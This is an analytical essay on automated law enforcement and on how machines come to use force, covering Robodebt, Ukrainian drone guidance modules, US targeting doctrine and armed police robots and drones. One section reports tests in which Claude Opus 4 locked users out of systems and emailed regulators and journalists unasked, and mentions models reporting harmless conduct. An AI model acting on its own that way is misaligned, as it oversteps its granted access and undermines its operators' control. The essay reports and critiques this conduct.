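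Strict enforcement can also help reform. Ulysses Grant argued in his 1869 inaugural address as US president that strictly enforcing bad laws is the most effective way to get them repealed. This is plausible for a law that annoys most voters, such as a speed limit that is far too low, but less so for a law that mainly burdens people with little political influence. When people first complained about Robodebt, for example, Australian ministers attacked them in the media.

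Kolt also warns that enforcement agents would give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls them. An AI company could direct its agents to enforce some laws and overlook others to suit its business, and an authoritarian government could use them to suppress dissent. A government that relies on people needs thousands of officials to cooperate, and some will leak documents or quietly refuse. Agents would be less likely to resist, unless their designers had built them to refuse unlawful orders. Kolt adds that if humans lost control of the agents altogether, the agents might enforce the law in ways nobody had chosen.

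He also expects a few AI models to underlie most legal agents, so separate agencies could share the same biases and make the same mistakes at the same time. An official in one office would then be less likely to catch an error made in another. Kolt acknowledges that his account mixes description of current uses with speculation about future ones. But the concentration of power requires only that agents replace enough of the people whose cooperation a government now needs, not that they be superintelligent.

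### The case for perfect enforcement

Better enforcement would protect the victims of many offences that now go unpunished, such as workers whose employers underpay them or pedestrians on a street where everyone speeds. It could also make punishment milder. A driver who has a 5% chance of getting a $200 fine pays $10 on average each time he speeds. If he were fined $10 every time, he would pay the same amount over time but never face a sudden $200 bill. Economists have used this kind of reasoning since Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s.

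The argument works only if legislators reduce penalties as detection improves, and they may not. Michigan still charged penalties of four times the overpayment when its software was producing more than five times the usual number of fraud cases.

A stronger argument is that officers don't show everyone equally the leniency that Hartzog wants to preserve in part. *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), a study of speeding tickets in Florida by Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello, found that officers often wrote down a speed just below the level at which the fine jumps. They did this less often for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white ones, whereas a camera does it for no one.

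Automation doesn't remove every kind of bias, however, because people still decide where to put the cameras and which laws to automate. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in mostly Black and Hispanic parts of Chicago had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in mostly white areas. In Australia, the government aimed its automated scheme at welfare recipients, although the royal commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule. In practice, automation would probably bring near-perfect enforcement only of the laws that powerful people cared about.

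The evidence of bias is a good reason to limit the discretion of individual officers, but a weaker reason to abolish leniency. For example, a city could program its cameras to send every driver a warning for a first offence, which would keep some leniency and apply it equally. This wouldn't help in cases nobody had foreseen, such as a driver rushing a choking child to hospital, so people would still need a quick way to reach a human who could cancel the fine.

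Wider enforcement also makes small error rates matter more. Suppose software checks a million benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. If it flags all 10,000 fraudulent claims and 2% of the 990,000 honest ones, it wrongly accuses 19,800 people, about two-thirds of everyone it flags. A human investigator with the same error rate who examined only the most suspicious files would wrongly accuse far fewer people, because she would check fewer honest claims.

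### AI models that report wrongdoing unasked

Australia and Michigan chose to give their software enforcement power, but an AI agent may take on part of an enforcer's job without anyone deciding that it should.

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Opus 4. Some tests placed the model in simulated workplaces where it came across serious wrongdoing by the people it worked for. When testers gave it tools, such as a command line or email, and told it to take initiative or act boldly, it often took drastic action, including locking users out of computer systems and sending evidence to journalists and law enforcement. In one scenario it found signs that a drug company was falsifying clinical trial data and emailed American regulators, though nobody had asked it to report anyone.

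According to Anthropic, earlier models had also done this, but Opus 4 did it more readily. The tests were artificial, with unusually bold instructions and free access to tools, so they don't show that ordinary users are likely to be reported. They do show that a general instruction can lead a model to treat access to tools as authority to use them. An employer who writes "act boldly" probably wants an assistant that finishes its work without constant questions, but the model may interpret the instruction as permission to contact the police.

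An AI agent that locks someone out of a system for an apparent breach goes further than reporting them, because it imposes a consequence. The ability to do this therefore counts as enforcement power, even if the company gave the agent an administrator account only to reset passwords.

A model in this position could be right. If managers really were hiding deaths in a drug trial, many people would want a human employee to alert the regulator, and an agent that kept working and said nothing would be helping to conceal them. But a model often sees only a few files and can't go and ask staff what they mean. Anthropic warned in the system card that the behaviour could misfire if a model had incomplete or misleading information. In October 2025, when it released Petri, a tool for testing models, it reported that models from several companies had sometimes tried to expose conduct that was plainly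 harmless, such as a company putting sugar in its sweets. Someone could also plant forged documents where an agent would find them, to get a rival investigated.

Anthropic has continued to test for unauthorised reporting in the audits described in its later system cards. In January 2026 it also set out a policy on such reporting in Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It accepted that a model might in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now, though, it wants Claude to more or less rule this out, because it thinks the model's judgement isn't good enough yet and mistakes could do serious harm. Claude can still object openly or refuse to continue.

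A company that uses an agent does not have to rely on the model following this policy. It can give the agent a read-only copy of a database and let it draft emails that only a person can send. It can also restrict outgoing messages to addresses inside the company and name an employee with whom the agent can raise concerns. These limits make the agent slower and less useful, and an employee who approves hundreds of emails a day may stop reading them. The police would need a similar check. If they used software to sort tips, the agent could report someone and the software could open an investigation before any person had looked at the evidence.

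## How a system already in service acquires the power to use force

An AI agent that has an email account for routine work can end up reporting someone to the police, though nobody planned it. Machines can come to use force in a similar way, through changes people make after the machine enters service. A later addition is any such change that gives a system a power to enforce laws or use force that it did not have before. One example is mounting a gun on an unarmed machine. Another is adding software to a drone that already carries explosives but needs a pilot to steer it into the target, so that it can finish the attack after the pilot has lost contact.

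A system already in service can gain the power to use force in five ways. Someone attaches a weapon, installs software, changes a rule, connects a general-purpose AI model to a weapon or targeting network, or sends an approved machine against a new kind of target or into a new place. New hardware or software changes what the system can do, and a new connection changes what it can access. A new rule changes only what it is allowed to do, so the machine looks the same as before.

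### Attaching a weapon

Ukrainian soldiers fly many first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, the same airframe can serve as a scout, signal relay, bomber or flying bomb, depending on what soldiers attach to it. Some drones in this war began as consumer products. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, quotes a soldier whose childhood hobby is now one of his main means of destroying infantry and equipment. Quadcopters carry hand grenades, mortar shells and anti-tank missiles.

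A unit very low in the hierarchy can decide to arm such a drone if it has a grenade and a release mechanism, and the decision may leave little record. Ukraine's military does formally approve drones, and cleared 140 aerial designs and configurations in the first nine months of 2024, but a soldier who straps a grenade to a camera drone doesn't have to apply for approval of a new design. He can also easily take the grenade off again. Of the five kinds of addition, this is the only one that a bystander can usually see. All of this is equally true of the drones that police forces already own.

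### Installing software: drones in Ukraine

An FPV pilot depends on a radio link that often fails in the last seconds of an attack. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, and hills or buildings can also block the signal. Even when the link holds, the pilot may see the video two or three seconds late, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%.

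Ukrainian companies responded with guidance modules, which are small computers with built-in software and often a camera. The module from one company, The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100 and fits where the drone's front camera usually goes. The pilot flies to the area, finds a truck in the video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the module takes over. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the outline of the target. Because the drone locks on from outside the jammer's range, it can keep flying toward the truck after it loses the pilot's signal.

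CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures are estimates that people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on in interviews, not results from a controlled trial, and some of those companies sell the modules. The estimates fit the study's finding that units now often need one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. On average, a unit would need almost seven drones per hit at a 15% success rate, and between one and two at 75%.

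The modules spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) reported that Ukraine aimed to have such guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. By June 2026, Defense One (2026) was describing dozens of AI products that controlled some functions of Ukrainian drones and ground robots.

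Most of this software leaves the choice of target to a person, so under the American definition the drones remain semi-autonomous weapons. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. In March 2026, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* still described military AI as mainly human-in-the-loop.

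But newer modules also influence the choice of target. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries has added a module called AURA to its existing Kolibri drone, after combat tests with two brigades. According to the company, as reported in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, the software draws a rectangle around each possible target, including ones the pilot might have missed, and homes in once the pilot confirms the attack. This probably helps a tired pilot, but it also means that in some attacks the software proposes the target and the pilot only agrees, perhaps with seconds to decide. Automation bias is likely in that kind of situation.

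Removing that confirmation may require little or no new hardware. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module was the first of five planned stages. The company was already testing automatic bomb release and targeting, and planned to add navigation without GPS and automatic take-off and landing. In the finished version, the pilot would launch the drone, mark a point on a map and wait for the drone to return. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a single loitering munition may already switch between attacks a human authorises and attacks the AI carries out, depending on the mission.

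Autonomous drones may already have killed people. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying a report in *New Scientist*, describes a test about two years earlier in which a Ukrainian company's ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The account comes from the manufacturer and concerns a single test, so it shows that someone was willing to try this, but not that it had become routine.

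Several parties share the decision to add software, since a company writes it, the defence ministry approves the module as a separate product, and a unit buys it. This process leaves a better record than taping on a grenade does, at least for the first version, but later versions can change what the module does without changing its name or casing. Removing the module or reinstalling older software is easy in principle, but an army that had trained most of its pilots on the automatic functions could not expect them to fly without them. Soldiers can learn to use those functions in as little as 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice.

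### Changing the rules

Without telling the public, the US military approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine sets out the official procedures by which American forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News obtained the text, and its report, carried by NDTV that June, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that faster warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

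The same edition warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the edition doesn't supply. It tells the military not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it says commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing the present and the new chapter is about the future, so the two don't conflict. But the assurance is looser than it sounds, because the official didn't define "critical" and the statement is true only if "AI technologies" excludes older automatic weapons such as the Phalanx missile-defence gun.

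Officers plan, train and buy equipment according to doctrine, so a commander who later lets software start an attack will be doing something her institution has told her to expect. The doctrine did not itself arm any machine or order anyone to use one differently. The waiver power at the Department of Homeland Security is more direct, since one official can sign a waiver that lets a tool do what the policy forbids.

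Senior officials usually make this kind of rule change, and it leaves a full written record inside the institution, but outsiders may see none of that record. The targeting doctrine isn't classified, yet the only edition available to the public dates from 2018, and the military has revised it at least twice since. A rule is quick to reverse on paper, because the people who approved one edition can approve another. But if units have meanwhile bought machines and cut staff on the assumption that AI will start the action, withdrawing the permission will leave them short of people to do the work.

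### Connecting a general-purpose model

A language model that summarises reports has no power to use force. Suppose a headquarters lets it read drone footage logs and intercepted messages, then asks it to rank the enemy positions it finds, and finally feeds the ranking into the program that assigns drones to targets. Nobody has retrained the model or attached a weapon to it. The last connection is the important change, because another machine can now act directly on the model's answer, where previously an officer had to read it and act on it, unless the engineers have put a person in between.

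Militaries have begun moving AI systems already in service towards the use of force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, a language model from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, a Chinese military model, among the systems that developers have demonstrated for command and targeting. In June 2026 the Pentagon, which already had Anthropic's tools on its classified networks, announced what its chief AI officer called "an interoperable network of AI agents". He said it would give commanders better information faster and keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

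Ukraine's Delta, which is battlefield software rather than a general-purpose model, shows how a targeting network can grow around an innocuous tool. According to CSIS, it began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. Developers then added applications one by one, including live video with AI analysis and tools for telling friend from foe. Griselda, a separate AI system that analyses chat messages and intercepted calls, now feeds its findings into Delta, where drone operators can see them and send drones to check. Those operators still stand between the text analysis and a strike. If a later version of Delta automatically sent armed drones to the same coordinates, Griselda would become part of a weapon, even if its developers had not changed its code.

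A software manager may approve a model's connection to an armed system, thinking of it as an IT job. The approval is then recorded in a contract, a technical ticket or a list of access permissions, where a lawyer who reviews weapons might never look. Technically, this is among the easiest additions to undo, because an administrator can cancel the model's access in seconds. It is harder to know which connections exist, especially when the model's output passes through two or three other programs before it reaches anything armed.

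### New targets and new places

An owner can also give a machine a new use of force by changing only where it goes or what it attacks. Ukraine's naval drones began as remote-controlled boats that carried explosives to Russian ships. In late 2024 and early 2025, Ukraine armed some of them with missiles, and according to Molloy they reportedly shot down several helicopters over the Black Sea in January 2025. That May, Ukrainian officials announced that the boats had brought down two fighter jets. In this case, attacking aircraft required a new weapon, so people had to make a deliberate engineering decision.

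An army can often put the same machine to a new use. It might send a drone that it approved for destroying tanks in open fields into a town, where most vehicles belong to civilians. ZIR, another Ukrainian guidance kit, can recognise infantry, tanks and artillery but also civilian cars and minivans, so the limits on what a drone attacks depend partly on its orders.

Software that works well in one setting can fail in another without any obvious sign. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting system trained on images of many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. As its engineers keep adjusting it to do well in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, and nobody will find out until it is used there. A team in Ukraine's defence ministry had a milder problem. In 2022 it trained models to spot Russian vehicles in footage from roadside cameras. When the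 Russians retreated from the north and their vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads, the models became much less useful. The team turned to drone footage, in which the angles and object sizes were different, and had to change how it built and tested its models.

The commander who plans the mission decides to give the machine a new job, perhaps without realising that she is making such a decision. The change appears in a mission order, but the machine gets no new part or software version. She can return it to its old job at any time, provided she realises that the new one is different. If the machine's approval specified the permitted targets and terrain, she could at least see when she had gone beyond it.

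### Two identical machines

People often object more strongly to arming a system after deployment than to buying one that was armed at the factory. One way to test this objection is to consider an army that buys two batches of ground robots from the same production line. The first batch arrives with a machine gun and targeting software. The second arrives with only cameras, and a year later the army adds the same gun and software. From then on, the robots in both batches have identical hardware and software.

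If one batch of robots is armed before deployment and the army arms another batch later, robots from the two batches are equally likely to shoot the wrong person when placed at the same checkpoint under the same orders. Anything worse about the robots armed later must therefore come from how they came to be armed.

The two robots will probably have been tested differently. The maker of the armed robot had to show a buyer that the whole machine worked, including the gun. The camera robot passed tests for driving and filming, and after a year without trouble its owners may feel they know it well and test only the added weapon. This objection disappears if the army puts the camera robot through every test the armed one passed.

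The thought experiment also obscures a difference in design. Engineers who know that a robot will carry a gun can give it a steadier frame and a physical switch that cuts power to the trigger. Most camera robots would lack both. If this one had them from the start, its maker planned for the gun while selling it as a camera platform, and buyers might fairly ask why it didn't tell them.

A second objection is that nobody outside the army gets to decide whether to make the update. Buying armed robots usually requires a budget line and perhaps a debate, while an update can pass as maintenance. Secrecy isn't unique to updates, since governments also buy weapons in secret. But the problem is worse in Ukraine because, as CSIS notes, the country has no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, so there is no formal point at which an update turns a drone into one and officials have to ask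 for permission.

This objection holds even if the tests are perfect. The people who live near the base or work beside the robots may have accepted them because they were unarmed. The army should ask them again before fitting the guns, but the question would no longer be neutral. By then the robots are paid for and in place, so arming them looks cheap and a refusal looks like a waste of equipment.

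The third objection concerns scale. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones to detect drones and missiles across about 20,000 square kilometres. When a new Russian drone appears, the developers spend about a week collecting recordings of it, then upgrade all the stations remotely. This works very well for microphones, but in a fleet of armed robots, a remote upgrade could also spread a mistake to every robot at once.

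Suppose the targeting software contains a fault that causes one wrongful shooting for every 10,000 days a robot is in service, and that engineers need ten days after the first shooting to find it. If the army arms 5,000 robots overnight with a software update, it can expect the first shooting after about two days and five more before the fix. If the factory delivers ten armed robots a day instead, the first shooting comes after about 40 days on average, when only about 400 are in service, and the expected number during the ten days of repair is just under one half. The danger comes from arming the whole fleet at once. An update makes that possible, but the army can also use an update to arm 50 robots first and wait, which gives it most of the benefit of gradual delivery.

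The worry also applies less to machines that are replaced quickly. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, according to Molloy, and most FPV drones fly only one attack. New software can therefore arrive gradually, in the replacements. Robots and gun turrets that stay in service for years are more exposed to a sudden change.

There is also a good case for adding force later. An army that has run the camera robot for a year knows how it behaves in mud, in the cold and under jamming, while an army that buys the robot already armed has to learn this with a loaded gun on board. Field use also produces data that no test range could provide. Antena 3's *Războiul viitorului* (2026) reported that Ukraine's defence minister announced in March 2026 that partners could train AI on millions of labelled images from thousands of combat missions. But a year of filming shows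 only how well the robot drives and sees, because it never had to decide whether to shoot, and pictures from the Ukrainian front contain little about how to treat a crowd in a city.

The other advantage is gradual rollout. The Fourth Law's plan lets engineers master one function before starting on the next, and Ukraine's purchase of 10,000 guided drones in 2024 gave it a chance to learn before it bought more. But small steps are politically riskier, because each looks like a modest improvement on the last. Tracking a target that a pilot has chosen leads to suggesting targets, then to attacking them if the link fails, and no one may ever explicitly decide that the machine should choose whom to kill.

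An army could keep the engineering benefit by deciding in advance which step needs separate approval. For a drone like the Kolibri, the obvious choice is the update that removes the pilot's confirmation. If officials name that step when they buy the first drones, they can't later treat it as maintenance, and engineers can still improve everything before it.

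## Arming police robots and drones

American police departments have seldom decided in advance which steps towards using force with robots or drones would need separate approval. They bought robots to inspect bombs and drones to look at emergencies, and considered using them for force later, in one case during a standoff with a gunman. So far, an officer has steered the machine remotely and decided when to use the weapon. But police drones increasingly fly themselves, so an armed one could leave the officer little to do except decide whether to fire.

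### Dallas, 2016

In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in an ambush in Dallas, then barricaded himself in a building and refused to surrender during long negotiations. Police killed him by steering a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives towards him and detonating them. Officers had devised the plan during the standoff, and the police chief, David Brown, approved it. There was no time to consult the city council.

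The argument for the decision is that the man had already killed five people and officers who went in after him might have died too. The main doubt is whether police had run out of alternatives. A robot that could carry explosives to him could also have carried tear gas, though nobody can say whether that would have worked.

The officers had attached a weapon to a robot their department already owned, and many other departments owned similar ones. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) traces the American debate about police "killer robots" to this incident.

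### San Francisco, 2022

AB 481, a California law that took effect in 2022, requires police to list their military-style equipment and get an elected body to approve a policy for its use. San Francisco's police had a dozen working ground robots, bought between 2010 and 2017 to examine bombs and see into dangerous places. The police had never used one to deliver an explosive, according to KQED's *Breed Defends New Policy Allowing SFPD to Deploy Robots*. The law led the city to put in writing, for the first time, whether police could use robots that way.

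The public defender's office asked the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to restore wording that barred police from using robots to apply force to anyone. The board refused, and on 29 November it voted 8–3 for a policy that let police use robots for deadly force in extreme cases.

The supervisors required officers to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, and conclude that these would not subdue the suspect, before using a robot as a deadly force option. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations could authorise that use. The police said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) described using explosive charges to break into a building where an armed person was hiding, and to incapacitate or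 disorient that person. The department classed such a charge as "intermediate" force, or as a higher category if it seriously injured or killed someone, so an officer could not know before detonating it which category would apply.

Mayor London Breed defended the policy by saying the robots were "not trained to shoot people". That was true, but opponents worried mainly about the officers steering them. Supervisor Dean Preston objected that the city was giving police a new way to kill only two years after the national protests over police violence. Supervisor Connie Chan, who voted in favour, said state law required the board to approve the equipment. But the board could have approved the robots for their old work while barring deadly force, as it did a week later.

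On 6 December, after a public outcry, the supervisors voted to ban police from using robots for deadly force and sent the issue back to a committee. Gordon Mar, one of the supervisors who switched sides, said he had grown uncomfortable with the precedent for other cities. Oakland's police had already dropped a similar proposal after a public backlash.

San Francisco's police still have most of the equipment they would need to arm a robot, but policy does not authorise them to do so. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 17 ground robots and no weaponised vehicles. In 2025 officers used small throwable robots seven times to locate suspects. The department also stocks detonating cord and blasting caps for breaching doors.

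### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The company asked the board to consider a Taser-equipped drone that police could use instead of a gun. The board worried that police would misuse the drone and use force more often, especially in Black and other heavily policed communities. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a limited trial.

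A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within ten days, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings, a use the board had never considered. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, had begged him to consult the board first, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Nine of the board's 12 or 13 members resigned (reports differ on the total). Smith then paused the programme. He called the drone "an idea, not a product" in a statement quoted in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

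Smith described the drone as remotely operated, but in a scenario in his 2019 book, much of the process is automated. A listening device detects shots, a drone drops from its mount, and a vision algorithm searches for muzzle flashes. Police then fire the Taser remotely, within about two seconds of the first shot. A person would formally decide to fire, but would have almost no time to check what the software had found. School shootings are also so rare that many of the alarms would probably be false.

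In January 2023 the former board members published recommendations for any such drone. They wanted minimum standards of accuracy and safety, approval by local lawmakers, and a rule that a human must always make the decision to use force. Axon had meanwhile set up a new advisory council, led by one of its own executives. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground vehicles, some of which can produce a bang as loud as a rifle to distract people. Axon said that year that it had not shipped a Taser drone, was still exploring the idea, and would never build a lethal drone.

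### Drones that answer emergency calls

In a "drone as first responder" programme, a drone waits in a docking station, often on a roof, and flies to an emergency call while officers are still driving there. Aviation rules normally require the pilot to keep a drone in sight, so the police need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA granted 976 of these waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it sped up the process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that more than 1,000 agencies had received waivers under the faster process by February 2026 (EFF, 2026). That total includes fire departments, and some of the police forces in it haven't started flying drones.

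The FAA has also begun to let one pilot control several aircraft. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that 12 agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, had permission for one pilot to fly up to four drones from Skydio, the largest American drone maker. Autonomy in flight is far from autonomy in the use of force, but it can weaken human oversight of force. If those four drones carried Tasers, a human could still be required to decide whether to fire, but she would be dividing her attention between four scenes.

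The case for unarmed drones is fairly strong. In Redmond, Washington, someone reported three teenagers in balaclavas waving what looked like rifles. A drone arrived before the officers, and its camera showed that the guns were replicas, according to Spider's Web's *Policjant jeszcze jedzie, a dron już patrzy. To przyszłość interwencji*. Officers who expected real rifles might have shot one of the boys. Axon credits Skydio's system with cutting response times to priority calls by up to 65%, but Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* notes that Axon didn't say how it measured this or which agencies the figure covers.

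### Skydio's no-weapons pledge

In 2020 Skydio published principles that included the sentence "We will not put weapons on our drones". It also promised to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in The Verge's *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines* that the company had "gotten some things wrong" by leading people to believe it would stop the military from arming its drones. He confirmed that the US Army had experimented with grenade droppers on Skydio drones and said some people thought the company should stop this.

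DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) describes a trial in Germany in which soldiers used a 3D-printed device to drop live grenades from a Skydio X10D. A human operator released the grenades, so the trial did not break the promise about autonomous weapons, which Bry has not withdrawn. Strictly speaking, it did not break the other promise either, because soldiers attached the device. But most readers of that promise would have expected the company to object.

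Bry gave two reasons for staying out of such decisions. The first is that a ban in the terms of service restrains only customers who obey it, and terrorists ignore it. The second is that soldiers risk their lives and answer to elected leaders, so they are better placed than engineers to choose their tools. He had already written in *Skydio Mission and Responsible Use Principles* that private industry should not be the final arbiter of how people use drones, so this is less of a reversal than it seems.

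Bry was talking about the military, and his second reason doesn't apply well to policing. If police departments obeyed a no-weapons clause, it would achieve its purpose whether or not criminals obeyed one too. For policing, Bry relies on local democracy, saying that city councils have to approve all of Skydio's police contracts and that residents who object can speak at the meeting.

### A magnet in Sacramento and a manual in New Orleans

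Three days after the interview, on 18 June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County surrounded a house where a wanted man was hiding. A drone found him holding a knife in a corner of the garage, and deputies thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. A member of the tactical team suggested attaching a magnet to the drone. The pilot then flew it up to the man's hand and pulled the knife away.

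The drone had no weapon and an officer flew it by hand, but taking a knife out of someone's grip is still a mild physical action against him. It probably made everyone safer. Deputies then sent in a police dog, and Radio Big Boy (2026) reported that the man needed treatment for a bite. As in Dallas, officers came up with the idea at the scene, and they gave a drone built for observation a new physical use.

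In New Orleans, the change was to written policy. The police department's drone manual, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2024), banned weapons of any kind. A version dated 21 June 2026, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026), banned them "without prior approval, in writing, from the Superintendent of Police", who is an appointed official. It kept a separate rule against deploying specialised weapons on people at protests and other special events. Otherwise, the superintendent alone could have authorised an armed drone.

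404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* reports that the city council voted 4–3 on 24 June to spend $250,000 on expanding the Skydio programme in the French Quarter, after police told members that the drones would not be armed. Around the same time, the June manual was on the department's website. A local group, Eye on Surveillance, noticed the new wording and began calling council members. The text disappeared on 30 June, and a version dated 1 July banned weapons and hazardous materials outright. The department said the earlier text was only a draft and that it would not arm its drones, but it didn't explain why the draft had gone online.

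It may well have been a draft, but the episode still weakens Bry's argument about city councils, because the council voted on the money while the police wrote the rules. An activist group was able to catch the change only because someone had published the document.

An outright ban may also be weaker than it looks. Both the 2024 manual and the June text let officers depart from the procedures in an emergency or with a captain's approval. It is unclear whether this exception covers the rule on weapons, but someone would be most likely to claim it does during a standoff like the one in Dallas.

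### Axon's stake in Skydio

On 5 November 2026, Axon announced that it would invest about $1.2 billion more in Skydio, raising its stake to about 37% (Tripathy, 2026, *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio*). Axon will also become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. The companies expect to complete the deal by the end of March 2027. Axon said Skydio has more than 1,500 public safety customers and estimated that 28 million Americans live within two miles of one of its first-responder docks.

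When Axon proposed a Taser drone in 2022, it lacked a large fleet stationed near the public. It is now buying a large minority stake in Skydio, which has one. The announcement contains no plan to arm the drones. If Axon returned to the idea, however, it could offer the Taser as an accessory to departments that already had the drones, docks and trained pilots, and a city council would be voting on a small addition to a familiar programme.

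### The case for arming police machines

The strongest reason to arm police robots and drones is safety. They can keep officers out of danger, and a drone with a Taser could sometimes replace a gun. Axon studied a *Washington Post* database of fatal police shootings and estimated that police could probably have used a less-lethal drone instead of lethal force in 57% of them. It estimated that combining drones and robots with a better handheld Taser might avert up to 72%.

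Axon sells Tasers and did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. The estimate also leaves out people whom a drone would shock when an officer on foot would have talked to them or let them go. If drones prevented hundreds of deaths a year, many people would accept a good number of extra Taser shocks, but Axon's figures give no way to estimate that number.

Speed matters most in a mass shooting, where people may die before the first officer arrives. In autumn 2026 the company Campus Guardian Angel planned to test school drones in Georgia and Florida. The drones can distract an attacker, crash into him or spray him with an irritant. EFF objects that the demonstrations used stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. It also argues that a gunman who shoots at a small moving drone may hit the people fleeing behind it.

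Supporters also argue that elected governments, not companies or campaigners, should decide what police may use. San Francisco is their best example, since its supervisors debated the policy in public, heard the reaction and changed their minds. The St. Louis example is less encouraging. STL.News' *St. Louis Police Drone Responds to First 911 Call* (2026) reported that the city's police board approved the rules for first-responder drones 4–1 in November 2026, with Mayor Cara Spencer casting the only vote against. She had received the draft rules two days earlier, at the same time as the press.

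### The case against

EFF opposes all weapons on police drones and robots, whether an officer or software controls them. Its main argument is mission creep, the tendency of police to acquire a tool for emergencies and then use it in ordinary work. In its 2022 response to Axon, EFF gave the example of phone-locating devices developed for foreign battlefields. American police later used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food.

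Police have used some machines sparingly and others routinely. San Francisco's police had robots for more than a decade without using one to deliver an explosive, although no written policy had addressed the robots' use of force. First-responder drones have spread into everyday policing much faster. An analysis cited by EFF found that many drone flights in Chula Vista, California, were for low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. In St. Louis, the first mission was a search for a man who had been knocking on doors and had already left. Police have to drive a bomb robot to the scene for a particular job, whereas they send a drone to whatever call comes in. If drones carried Tasers as standard equipment, they would bring them to low-risk calls too.

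The other worry is that remote force is too easy to use. Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at EFF, told 404 Media that an officer who has to draw a weapon must face another person, while one at a console only presses a button. Axon's former advisers made a similar point and added that members of a team may each feel less responsible for a decision they make together. EFF also notes that the target may not hear a drone's commands, or may be too confused by the machine to follow them.

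An officer who is out of danger can also wait, so the effect of distance probably depends on the situation. Distance could well save lives when the suspect is armed and officers are frightened, but do harm when the suspect is uncooperative and someone wants to end the encounter quickly. This is a reason to restrict armed machines to the first kind of case, as San Francisco tried to do. EFF doubts that such restrictions last.

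EFF also argues that company promises restrain armed police drones more than laws do, and it has good reason for concern. In 2022, Axon's advisers could resign but could not stop the project, and in 2026, Skydio's chief executive disowned part of a published commitment in an interview.

### Which states and cities prohibit armed police machines

Several states, including North Dakota, Minnesota and Virginia, restrict weapons on police drones. North Dakota banned lethal weapons in 2015, but legislators removed less-lethal weapons from the original ban after lobbying on behalf of the police. Minnesota and Virginia have broader bans. Since 2018, federal law has also barred anyone from flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" unless the FAA authorises it. The federal law may not cover a mild irritant, and it doesn't apply to ground robots.

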